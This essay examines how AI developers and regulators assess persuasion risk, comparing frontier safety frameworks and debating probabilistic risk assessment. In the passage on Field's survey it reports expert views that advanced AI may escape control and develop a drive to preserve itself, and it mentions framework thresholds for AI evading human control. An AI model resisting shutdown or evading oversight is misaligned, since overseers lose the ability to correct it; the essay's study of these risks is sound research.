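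In practice, Google DeepMind relies mostly on tests of what its models can do. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches the actual threshold, and it treats the risk from a model below the actual threshold as acceptable. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new manipulation tests that include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

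Google considers likelihood once a model has reached the threshold. It then approves the model's safeguards for release if they reduce "the increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level, which again has no number. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. One factor is whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for one company, but several leading models are already about as persuasive as campaign advertisements or more so. If every developer reasons this way, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk grows.

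The framework also recommends a level of protection against theft for such a model, because anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that make it work, may be able to remove its safeguards. For manipulation, the recommended level is "Security Level 2+", which builds on a RAND scale and adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups through measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google argues against much costlier measures because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

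Google recommends at least as much protection for models that could be used for manipulation as for those open to other kinds of misuse. It recommends the same level for models that help with chemical or biological weapons, where it considers defences hard to build but expects that the people who would gain most from the model could not mount a serious theft. It reserves Level 4 for models that could fully automate its own AI research. The argument from slowness is weaker than it looks because, although slow harm gives the public time to notice and adapt, nobody can recall stolen weights.

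Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover weapons and AI systems that might evade human control, but not manipulation. Lower thresholds seem better suited to manipulation, because its harm may build up gradually and an early, modest response would be most useful. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, welcomes the lower thresholds in general but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

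### Coloured zones in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, links test results to decisions more directly. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at an intolerable level, creating three zones. Developers may release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone they must strengthen safeguards and control the release, much like under the regulator's conditional limit, and in the red zone they must suspend development or release. For persuasion and manipulation, the laboratory placed none of the models it tested in the red zone and most in the yellow zone, because they influenced people effectively.

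Evaluators can sort a model into a zone by comparing its test result with two lines, without estimating any probabilities. But whoever sets the red line has to decide how much persuasive ability is intolerable, which depends on how much harm they expect it to cause.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion and its partial return

OpenAI once had a persuasion threshold too. The first version of its Preparedness Framework rated a model "critical" if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the persuasion category that April and kept three others: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

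OpenAI explained that its framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not. According to *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, on the programming site C# Corner, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. A gradual change in public opinion fits these criteria poorly, because people have always tried to persuade one another and opinions can change back.

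Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but argued that no such response could cope with a model at the old critical level. He also thought developers should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. He reported an evaluation of OpenAI's argument by the company's own model, o3, which recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for extreme abilities, which no experiment has come near. It is less clear that the old threshold would have helped with effects of the size researchers have found, since a model could slightly influence millions of people without being able to convince almost anyone of anything.

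Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained on X that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune (2025). That would be a serious gap for persuasion, because later training alone can make a model noticeably more persuasive.

OpenAI returned to manipulation a year later in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It published the framework on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU, according to *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (Marchetti, 2026). The Preparedness Framework also remains in force.

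OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of its four systemic risks. For each of the other three, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets out three tiers. It sets out no tiers for manipulation and writes that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release.

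OpenAI's point about monitoring is reasonable, since influence operations depend on what people do with a model as much as on what the model can do. But its published approach falls short of the Code it has signed. For manipulation, the Code requires measurable tiers and a probability estimate, which can be a single word.

For other dangers, OpenAI can act without a probability, because it treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show otherwise. In August 2026 it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. A regulator applying the same test to harm from persuasion would struggle to rule out the spreading state, because the highest estimate for a familiar chatbot that takes a side is above one point. But a regulator who acted on whatever it could not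 rule out would ignore how much of the range lies below one point.

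## How probabilistic risk assessment is applied to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lets regulators weigh the whole range of possible harm, not only the worst case they can't rule out. Analysts list the paths from a hazard to a harm, give each path a probability and a severity, and compare the result with a level of risk society is willing to accept.

### What AI assessors borrow from reactors and aircraft

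Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) matured in the nuclear and space industries. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published the Reactor Safety Study, whose analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. The older approach was to check that a plant could survive a fixed list of severe accidents. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that equipment failures and human errors combined at Three Mile Island in 1979 in a way that had been hard to predict with such checks.

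Regulators still use both approaches. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Touzet and her co-authors, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, want guarantees of this kind for the gravest AI risks. They concede that developers can't yet provide them, because training produces a model whose inner workings nobody designed or fully understands. For the wider range of risks, they outline a system in which developers estimate the probability and size of each harm and regulators compare the estimates with a limit set in advance.

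*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller procedure and includes a workbook for carrying it out. The procedure traces accidents step by step, a method taken from nuclear safety. The paper cites aviation to show that a rule can set a maximum probability of failure. Aviation's strictest requirements demand a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. AI assessors lack the long records of part failures that aircraft engineers have, so the procedure uses broad probability bands instead of exact probabilities. It also sorts harms into six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic.

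### From a list of hazards to an event tree

Assessors using this procedure begin with four lists: the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access and the parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and work out what harm becomes possible. They consider harms from the system doing something badly and harms from it doing something well. Mass persuasion falls mainly in the second group. The procedure covers many hazards but gives less detail about each one, which Wisakanto and colleagues defend as "a mediocre answer to the right question".

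Assessors then trace each path from cause to harm. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later step, depending on whether the step succeeds.

Cyberattacks suit event trees because they have distinct steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), another SaferAI project, modelled nine kinds of attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. In one attack, a criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized company, locks its files and demands a ransom.

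Suppose the group is already inside the network. Without help from AI, the SaferAI team put its chance of gaining administrator-level control at 70 per cent, of then spreading to other machines at 65 per cent, and of locking the files at 80 per cent. About 30 per cent of victims then pay. These four steps make a small event tree:

| How the attack ends | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
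| No administrator-level control | 0.3 | 30.0% |
| Control, but no spread | 0.7 × 0.35 | 24.5% |
| Spread, but files not locked | 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.2 | 9.1% |
| Files locked, victim refuses to pay | 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 25.5% |
| Victim pays | 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 10.9% |

The full model has further steps, including the break-in itself, so an attack launched from outside succeeds less often. To turn the chance of success into a yearly risk, the team multiplies four quantities:

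expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

Its most likely number of criminal groups for this attack is 10, and the typical ransom is around $100,000. If each group got into 20 networks a year (an invented figure), victims would pay about $2.2 million annually. If AI then raised each of the first three probabilities by ten percentage points, the chance of payment would rise from 10.9 to 16.2 per cent and the annual total to $3.2 million.

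### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Past attacks supply some of these probabilities, but not the ones for attackers with better AI than anyone has yet used. Analysts estimate those through structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and comparing judgements. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They told the experts which hacking tasks a hypothetical AI could complete. For each quantity in the ransomware model, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates individually. Modelling this one attack required 50 such judgements from each expert per round.

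The experts differed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Their estimates of the open-ended quantities also moved further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. An expert whose estimate is far from the others has reason to give a wide range, and some experts did so consistently while others hardly did at all. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

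SaferAI also tried simulating experts with a language model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of open-ended quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the risk model multiplies estimates together, the increase in risk calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times that calculated from the simulated ones.

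Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that numbers like these are easier to judge beside familiar chances. For example, 25 per cent is the chance of tossing two heads in a row. When assessors in a team still disagree, Wisakanto's procedure has them examine each other's reasoning and then choose the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk. Because this estimate is already cautious, a regulator who adds a safety margin is counting some of that caution twice.

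### Steps that depend on one another

An AI that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with others, in which case multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong probability for the whole attack. A Bayesian network accounts for this dependence using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which each item has a probability for every combination of its causes.

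Suppose there is an even chance that attackers have a very capable AI, and that each of two steps in an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time with it and 30 per cent without it. The attackers have the AI for both steps or for neither, so the chance that both succeed is half of 0.81 plus half of 0.09, or 45 per cent. Multiplying the average success rate for each step, 60 per cent, would give only 36 per cent. Analysts can also use the network to update probabilities after an event. If they see the first step succeed, the probability that the attackers have the capable AI rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance that the second step succeeds rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

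*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, reports that most current models of AI risk leave out links between their quantities. A model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45, so estimating every link soon becomes impractical.

### Simulation and the tolerance level

Each input is uncertain, so the total is too. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every input from its range, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. The SaferAI team draws all the values in each run from the same expert, so one expert's pessimistic estimates aren't mixed with another's optimistic ones.

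Uncertainty can raise the average as well as widen the range. The team's most likely number of ransomware groups is 10, with a range of 1 to 40. It models such quantities with a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If 1 and 40 were hard limits, the mean would be 13.5 groups, and the expected ransom total would rise from $2.2 million to $2.9 million.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), comparing the estimated risk with a tolerance level is the least developed step for AI, because developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. California requires large developers to assess whether their models could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. This requirement specifies the size of the harm but not how probable it must be to make a release unacceptable.

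### What changes for persuasion

Touzet and colleagues describe a formula from Wisakanto's procedure that multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. For persuasion, experiments have largely settled the first by showing that AI already out-persuades expert humans in text chat. The other two are much harder to estimate for persuasion than for ransomware.

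One reason is that a slow change in opinion has no initiating event. Touzet and her co-authors sketch a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, with branches for convincing fakes, human overseers who miss them and recommendation systems that spread them. A fault tree can work for a campaign that somebody launches. When millions of ordinary conversations each move a few people slightly, analysts have to estimate how much happens at each step instead of whether it happens. They also lack a shared list of steps, because nobody has produced an equivalent of ATT&CK for manipulation.

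People also persuade one another. Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so an analyst can't draw an arrow from voters' opinions back to those same opinions. She can make a copy of the network for each week, but every copy adds more quantities to estimate. If each person whom AI lastingly persuades then persuades an average of *r* others, who do the same, the total shift in opinion is the direct shift multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*). The multiplier is 1.25 when *r* is 0.2, 2 when it is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9.

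Rivals also adapt, which is already a problem in cybersecurity. The ransomware gang Cl0p used to lock files and steal data but now increasingly just steals data, so a model built around locked files would miss much of what it does. In politics, a party that sees a rival's chatbot winning votes will probably deploy its own, so the share of the first chatbot's effect that rival messages cancel depends on how large that effect is. A model built as a chain of fixed links leaves out this dependence. Simulating individual campaigns and voters could include it, but would require rules for their behaviour that researchers have not yet established.

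People also disagree about severity. The SaferAI team counts cyber losses in dollars, and Wisakanto's severity scale covers deaths and economic and environmental damage, among other things. A shift in opinion has no agreed unit, and people who welcome the shift won't call it a harm. Disagreement about severity matters as much as disagreement about probability, because expected loss is probability times severity. Suppose the regulator in the running example tolerates an expected loss of 10 units. If the loss in the spreading state is 100 units, she can accept free release as long as her credence in that state is no more than 0.1. If critics persuade her that the loss is 200 units, her credence must be no more than 0.05.

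### A rough assessment of the spreading state

A rough assessment is still possible despite these difficulties. For a familiar chatbot that takes a side, multiplying the estimates for each link from laboratory to population gave a lasting shift of between 0.0005 and 1.5 points. To turn that range into a probability of "spreading", an analyst has to decide how likely each value of each link is.

Two ways of doing so sound equally neutral. She can treat equal distances as equally likely, so that a laboratory-to-field discount between 0.1 and 0.2 has the same probability as one between 0.5 and 0.6. Or she can treat equal ratios as equally likely, so that a discount between 0.1 and 0.2 has the same probability as one between 0.5 and 1. With independent links and one conversation per person, the probability of a lasting shift of at least one point is then:

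| Persuasion between people | Equal distances equally likely | Equal ratios equally likely |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.12% | 0.006% |
| Doubles the shift (*r* = 0.5) | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Triples the shift (*r* = 0.67) | 12% | 1.4% |

In the regulator's example, no limit gives the lowest expected loss when her credence in "spreading" is below about 9 per cent. If people don't pass the effect on, both methods put her credence far below that. If passing it on triples the effect, she would choose the conditional limit under one method and no limit under the other, and the experiments give her no reason to prefer either method. The figures are also conditional on the chatbot taking a side, so she would have to multiply them by the probability that it does. Repeated conversations could raise them.

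### How far experts disagree

Experts might be able to settle such choices, but their record so far is discouraging. When Chen and colleagues asked experts about video advertisements, the experts' estimates of the laboratory-to-field discount alone differed by a factor of 60.

The gap is wider still for AI catastrophe. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together to debate the risk, the two groups' typical estimates were about 250 times apart, at 0.1 per cent and 25 per cent. Individual researchers differ even more. Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

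For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, whose answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off and that others exaggerate the danger. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers' average agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 among academics.

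The least worried respondents were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs with different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample is also weak, because only about a tenth of those invited responded, and safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, made up 9 per cent of respondents.

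Still, the two clusters disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI will be, and a better estimate of one step in a chain wouldn't resolve that. Averaging their estimates doesn't help much either, because neither cluster believes the result. The ordinary average of 0.1 and 25 per cent is about 12.6 per cent, while the geometric average, which works with ratios, is 1.6 per cent. Some theorists conclude that a gap this wide should be treated as ignorance instead of being averaged.

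### The case for a rough model

Defenders of PRA reply that experts disagree whether or not anyone writes the numbers down. Bayesians add that choosing a policy already implies a probability. Murray and colleagues publish their estimates so that other specialists can identify exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with a rating such as "moderate". They don't yet recommend using the exact figures to make decisions.

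The rough assessment of persuasion can be criticised in the same way. Anyone who finds 12 per cent absurd has to reject the assumed feedback, the ranges or the way probability is spread across them. In the table, changing the assumption from no feedback to a tripling raises the probability at least a hundredfold, so a study of whether persuaded people persuade their friends would probably be more useful than another measurement of a single conversation.

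Two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the possible interventions in the same order, as in an example from Jackson and colleagues. The regulator can't count on this, because her ranking changes at 9 per cent and plausible models give estimates above and below that figure.

Criticism can remove mistakes from a model without showing that the final number is right. Nobody can check a model of a catastrophe that hasn't happened the way actuaries check a flood model against floods, and waiting for the catastrophe would defeat the purpose of assessing the risk. The US Navy won't certify a submarine as safe based on probability estimates, because nobody can verify them. It relies on inspections and tests, such as tests of whether the hull withstands a given pressure. A regulator can test how persuasive a model is, and field experiments could narrow the range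 for the laboratory-to-field discount, but the regulator has no equivalent test for a whole population.

Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantifying AI risk, warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially ones that look precise. A minister who hears "4.6 per cent" may never learn that the figure depends on a guess about how often people persuade their friends.

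## The case for dropping probabilities

Some critics think that a minister should never hear a figure like 4.6 per cent, and others think that the analyst should never have calculated it. Their arguments can lead to three conclusions, which people often run together:

- analysts should not publish the probability;
- governments should not base policy on it;
- nobody should have such a probability at all, even privately.

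Murray and colleagues publish their estimates of cyber risk but don't recommend basing decisions on the exact figures. Conversely, a regulator could act on a credence she never reveals. So even if publishing a number would mislead the public, it doesn't follow that she should stop using it, or that she could stop.

Critics have four main arguments, most of which they developed for estimates of human extinction from AI. Not all four apply to persuasion.

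### No comparable past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue from two premises:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from similar past cases, by deduction from a trusted theory, or by personal judgement with a track record behind it.
2. None of these works for extinction caused by AI.

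They conclude that such estimates lack the justification that public policy needs. They don't object to forecasting as academic work, or to companies using the results.

Induction works for car insurers because their estimates, which may vary by 20 per cent depending on which past drivers they count, are close enough to set premiums. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparable cases. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, we cannot infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can use deduction to estimate the risk from asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

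That leaves personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent to extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent.

It is hard to tell from track records who is right, because overestimating rare events hardly affects a forecaster's score. Underestimating them can hurt it far more. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the other would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million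 forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under another common rule. These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule, but that is still far more than anyone will make.

The tournament's early results support part of this argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so it gives little guidance on whose extinction estimates to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, superforecasters' do. But on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability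 of only 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for subject experts.

Defenders of forecasting reply that many supposedly unique events can be predicted. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom *Risk and uncertainty* quotes, collected hundreds of questions about events that clever people had called unique. The best forecasters were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 30 per cent chance happened about 30 per cent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such results for geopolitics but think that extinction from AI is much further from any precedent.

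A forecast can also be useful before anyone knows whether it was right, because people can compare how new evidence would change their minds. Suppose one analyst gives "spreading" a probability of 1 per cent and another gives it 20. If a field experiment found that chatbots were as persuasive as in the laboratory, the first would move to 10 per cent and the second to 25. By comparing these answers, they learn that the second analyst already partly expected that result, and that the experiment could do a lot to bring their views together. They might not have noticed this if they had only said "unlikely" and "quite possible".

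The lack of comparable cases is a weaker objection for persuasion than for extinction. Advertising, partisan media and earlier campaigns are partial precedents, even if effects vary by topic and country. Researchers have also measured some of the steps between an effect in one conversation and an effect on a population. To estimate how much effects shrink outside the laboratory, officials could ask forecasters to predict the results of field experiments before anyone runs them, and score the answers within months. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's economic effects. For persuasion, their argument is mainly a reason to build a track record before relying on anyone's estimate.

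### Outcomes nobody has listed

Even a forecaster with an excellent record can assign probabilities only to outcomes she has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that a set of probabilities requires a list of the possible outcomes. Nobody can complete that list for advanced AI, so any estimate of total risk leaves out an unknown amount. This goes beyond Knight's problem, in which people can list the outcomes but can't say how likely they are. If a new drug might damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage is and only have to find out how often the drug causes it, whereas AI may cause new kinds of harm.

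In *Radical uncertainty*, the economist John Kay sets out a related position, which he shares with Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. They call uncertainty "radical" when people can neither resolve it by finding out more nor describe it with well-founded probabilities. Some events that people foresaw are uncertain in this sense. In their book, they told readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. Nobody needed an answer to such a specific question. A health ministry deciding how many masks to store needs to know the chance of a serious pandemic anywhere in the next ten years, and it can estimate at least a rough rate from past pandemics.

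Bayesians deal with unlisted outcomes by adding a catch-all. *Risk and uncertainty* quotes Nate Soares, who assigns a credence to "something I haven't thought of". His example is a cure for Alzheimer's disease within 70 years. If he expects most surprises to make a cure easier, he raises his credence in it, and if he expects most to make it harder, he lowers it. If he has no idea which way they will go, he leaves his credence unchanged but expects to change it a lot later.

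The regulator's two states already cover every possible size of shift, because a lasting shift is either below one point or not. She could still have missed a way for AI to cause one. Suppose she gives "spreading" a credence of 0.05 if only the paths she knows about matter. She then puts a probability of 0.1 on some unlisted path mattering, and in that case considers the two states equally likely. Her overall credence is:

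0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

That is just above the threshold of about 9 per cent at which the conditional limit becomes better than having no limit. If she had given the unlisted path a probability of 0.02, her credence would have been 0.059 and having no limit would have been better. The catch-all keeps her probabilities consistent, but she has almost no basis for deciding how large to make it. Her table of losses also leaves out harms other than a shift in opinion, such as people ceasing to trust any argument, and a catch-all probability doesn't measure how bad those harms would be.

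Carpenter and colleagues would keep probabilities. They want one group to write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The groups would repeat this many times so that fewer harms remain unimagined. They base this proposal on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

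An analyst who skips this work will underestimate the average yearly loss from an imagined type of catastrophe by:

(1 − chance of noticing it anyway) × expected events per year × average loss per event

If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost 1,000 units, its expected loss is 10 units a year. An analyst with a 20 per cent chance of noticing the event would miss 8 of those 10 units on average. This calculation depends on the underwriters' estimates being right on average, which nobody can check for an event that hasn't happened.

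A more serious limitation for persuasion is that the method would, by design, leave out a slow drift in public opinion. Carpenter and colleagues divide losses into gradual changes and sudden jumps, and the stories improve only the estimate of the jumps. Writers could adapt the method by describing how opinion might move over ten years, but the underwriters would then have to estimate the size of a trend instead of the frequency of an event.

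Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also argues that uncertainty about the possible states affects every estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe and, like Carpenter and colleagues, wants risk assessments to account for it. An incomplete list of states is a good reason to distrust a total that looks final, but people can still estimate the parts they can describe.

### One number among many

An analyst with a complete list of possible outcomes would still have to assign each one a probability. That probability should reflect the evidence, but the evidence on AI persuasion fits 4 per cent about as well as 5 or 12 per cent. If nothing favours one of these numbers over the others, an analyst who picks one claims to know more than she does.

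The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whom *Risk and uncertainty* also quotes, holds that evidence can be too thin to justify precise probabilities. This problem is extreme for estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. The 2025 survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard method for calculating them, and Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) finds little empirical evidence supporting them.

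Kay makes a similar complaint about Monte Carlo simulations. He accepts that they can illustrate the range of outcomes or identify the inputs that matter most, but adds, "Different guesstimates of the same thing do not constitute a probability distribution." This is a fair criticism of the rough assessment of persuasion, because its result depended heavily on which of two neutral-sounding assumptions the analyst chose.

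In *Risk and uncertainty*, Michael Aird replies that we are never completely ignorant. He compares two forecasts for a new virus, that it will kill up to a million people and that it will kill more than a trillion. Anyone would call the first more likely, so everyone knows something about even a very unfamiliar danger. Aird quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser, who compares throwing away a weak probability to a pilot with poor eyesight closing her eyes.

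Aird is right that ignorance comes in degrees, but we can know something about a risk without knowing enough to pick one number. We can rule out a trillion deaths, for example, because there aren't a trillion people. That kind of knowledge doesn't help the regulator choose between 1.4 and 12 per cent, the two probabilities in the rough assessment when persuasion between people triples the shift. The regulator should still use what is known, but shouldn't report a precise probability.

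An arbitrary choice of probability does no harm if every value under consideration leads to the same policy. In the regulator's example, the conditional limit is the best policy at any probability between about 9 and 56 per cent, so an analyst who can't decide between 15 and 40 per cent doesn't need to. The choice does matter if she can't decide between 1.4 and 12 per cent, because the best policy changes at about 9 per cent. Even then, she could give the range and describe how strong the knowledge behind it is, as Wilson and colleagues advise. The objection therefore counts much more against using a single precise probability than against using probabilities at all.

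Bayesians also have formal arguments that anyone without a consistent set of probabilities can end up accepting a series of bets that is sure to lose. Kay answers that rational people decline to bet on most things. That works for a horse race, but the regulator can't decline to choose, because leaving AI persuasion unlimited is one of her options. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about public risks in general, and argues that where doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to rough and contested probabilities. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials behind their warnings. The example shows that people must sometimes act on weak evidence, but not that they must first turn that evidence into one number.

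### Restricting freedom on a contested estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection, which would apply even if a forecaster happened to be right. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe depend on such beliefs, so the state should not use these estimates to justify restricting AI development. A restriction on open models, for example, would fall mainly on the people and companies who stand to benefit from them, and officials would have to justify that burden with a probability they couldn't explain.

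Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve "optimist" for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower.

This political objection is especially strong for persuasion, because a strict cap would limit which arguments people can hear and how well anyone can make them. A citizen might accept a reactor safety rule that she can't check but reject an official estimate of how easily AI could sway her. The conditional limit is easier to defend because it would do much less harm than the cap if the danger turns out to be small, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that lower-stakes policies don't need forecasts that satisfy every reasonable person.

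But unreliable forecasts also undermine confidence in leaving AI unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk. That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A critic can reasonably ask that policies also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

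None of the regulator's options passes both tests. In the contained state, the conditional limit loses 6 units and the strict cap loses 25, so neither is worth having if the risk is negligible. Setting no limit is the only option that passes that test, but it loses 100 units in the spreading state. Someone who insists that a policy be worth having even when the risk is negligible has in effect chosen no limit before looking at the probability.

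Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the two mistakes are not morally equal. They place the burden of evidence on people who want to restrict freedom, and many liberals would agree that the state needs a stronger reason to interfere than to hold back. But this is a view about how the state should use its power, and it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Citizens could also object when developers expose them to a risk because of a contested belief that it is small. A regulator who gives freedom extra weight could do so openly by adding a penalty to both limits in her table.

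More recent work on AI governance reaches weaker conclusions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that governance "cannot solely rest on" probabilistic risk assessment. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that it cannot depend on a single forecast of technological progress. Both positions are easy to accept, but they still allow officials to use probabilities alongside other evidence.

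### Why the two sides talk past each other

Some of the disagreement comes from different habits of reporting beliefs. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes people who report what their own model of the world implies ("inside view" norms) from people who first adjust for gaps in their model that they can't identify ("Knightian" norms). Someone who follows Knightian norms might be unable to imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate, and still put the chance at 10 or 30 per cent because the subject is so unfamiliar.

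Ngo describes a conversation that goes wrong for this reason. One person puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 90 per cent, meaning that she sees almost no plausible way to avoid it. The other thinks she is claiming to predict the future with great confidence, and replies that nobody can do that. They then argue about forecasting and never discuss her reasons. Ngo would prefer her to say that she sees very few plausible paths to survival. Both people can examine that claim, however much each allows for the unknown.

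A fuller answer would give separate percentages for true, false and Knightian uncertainty. In practice, Ngo writes, people often add the Knightian part to "false", and treat "true" as the side with the burden of proof. Two officials could therefore agree on all of an analyst's figures and still choose different policies, because they place the burden of proof differently. Suppose the analyst reports 2 per cent for "spreading", 68 per cent for "contained" and 30 per cent for Knightian uncertainty. If supporters of a limit have the burden of proof, the 30 per cent goes to "contained", her credence in "spreading" stays at 2 per cent, and no limit is best. If developers have to show that their models are safe, the 30 per cent goes to "spreading", her credence in it rises to 32 per cent, and the conditional limit is best.

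Ngo underestimates this problem. He thinks Knightian uncertainty often makes little difference to action, because the best strategy is usually the one a person's actual models support. That may be true for a researcher choosing what to work on, but a regulator has to decide what to do about the 30 per cent.

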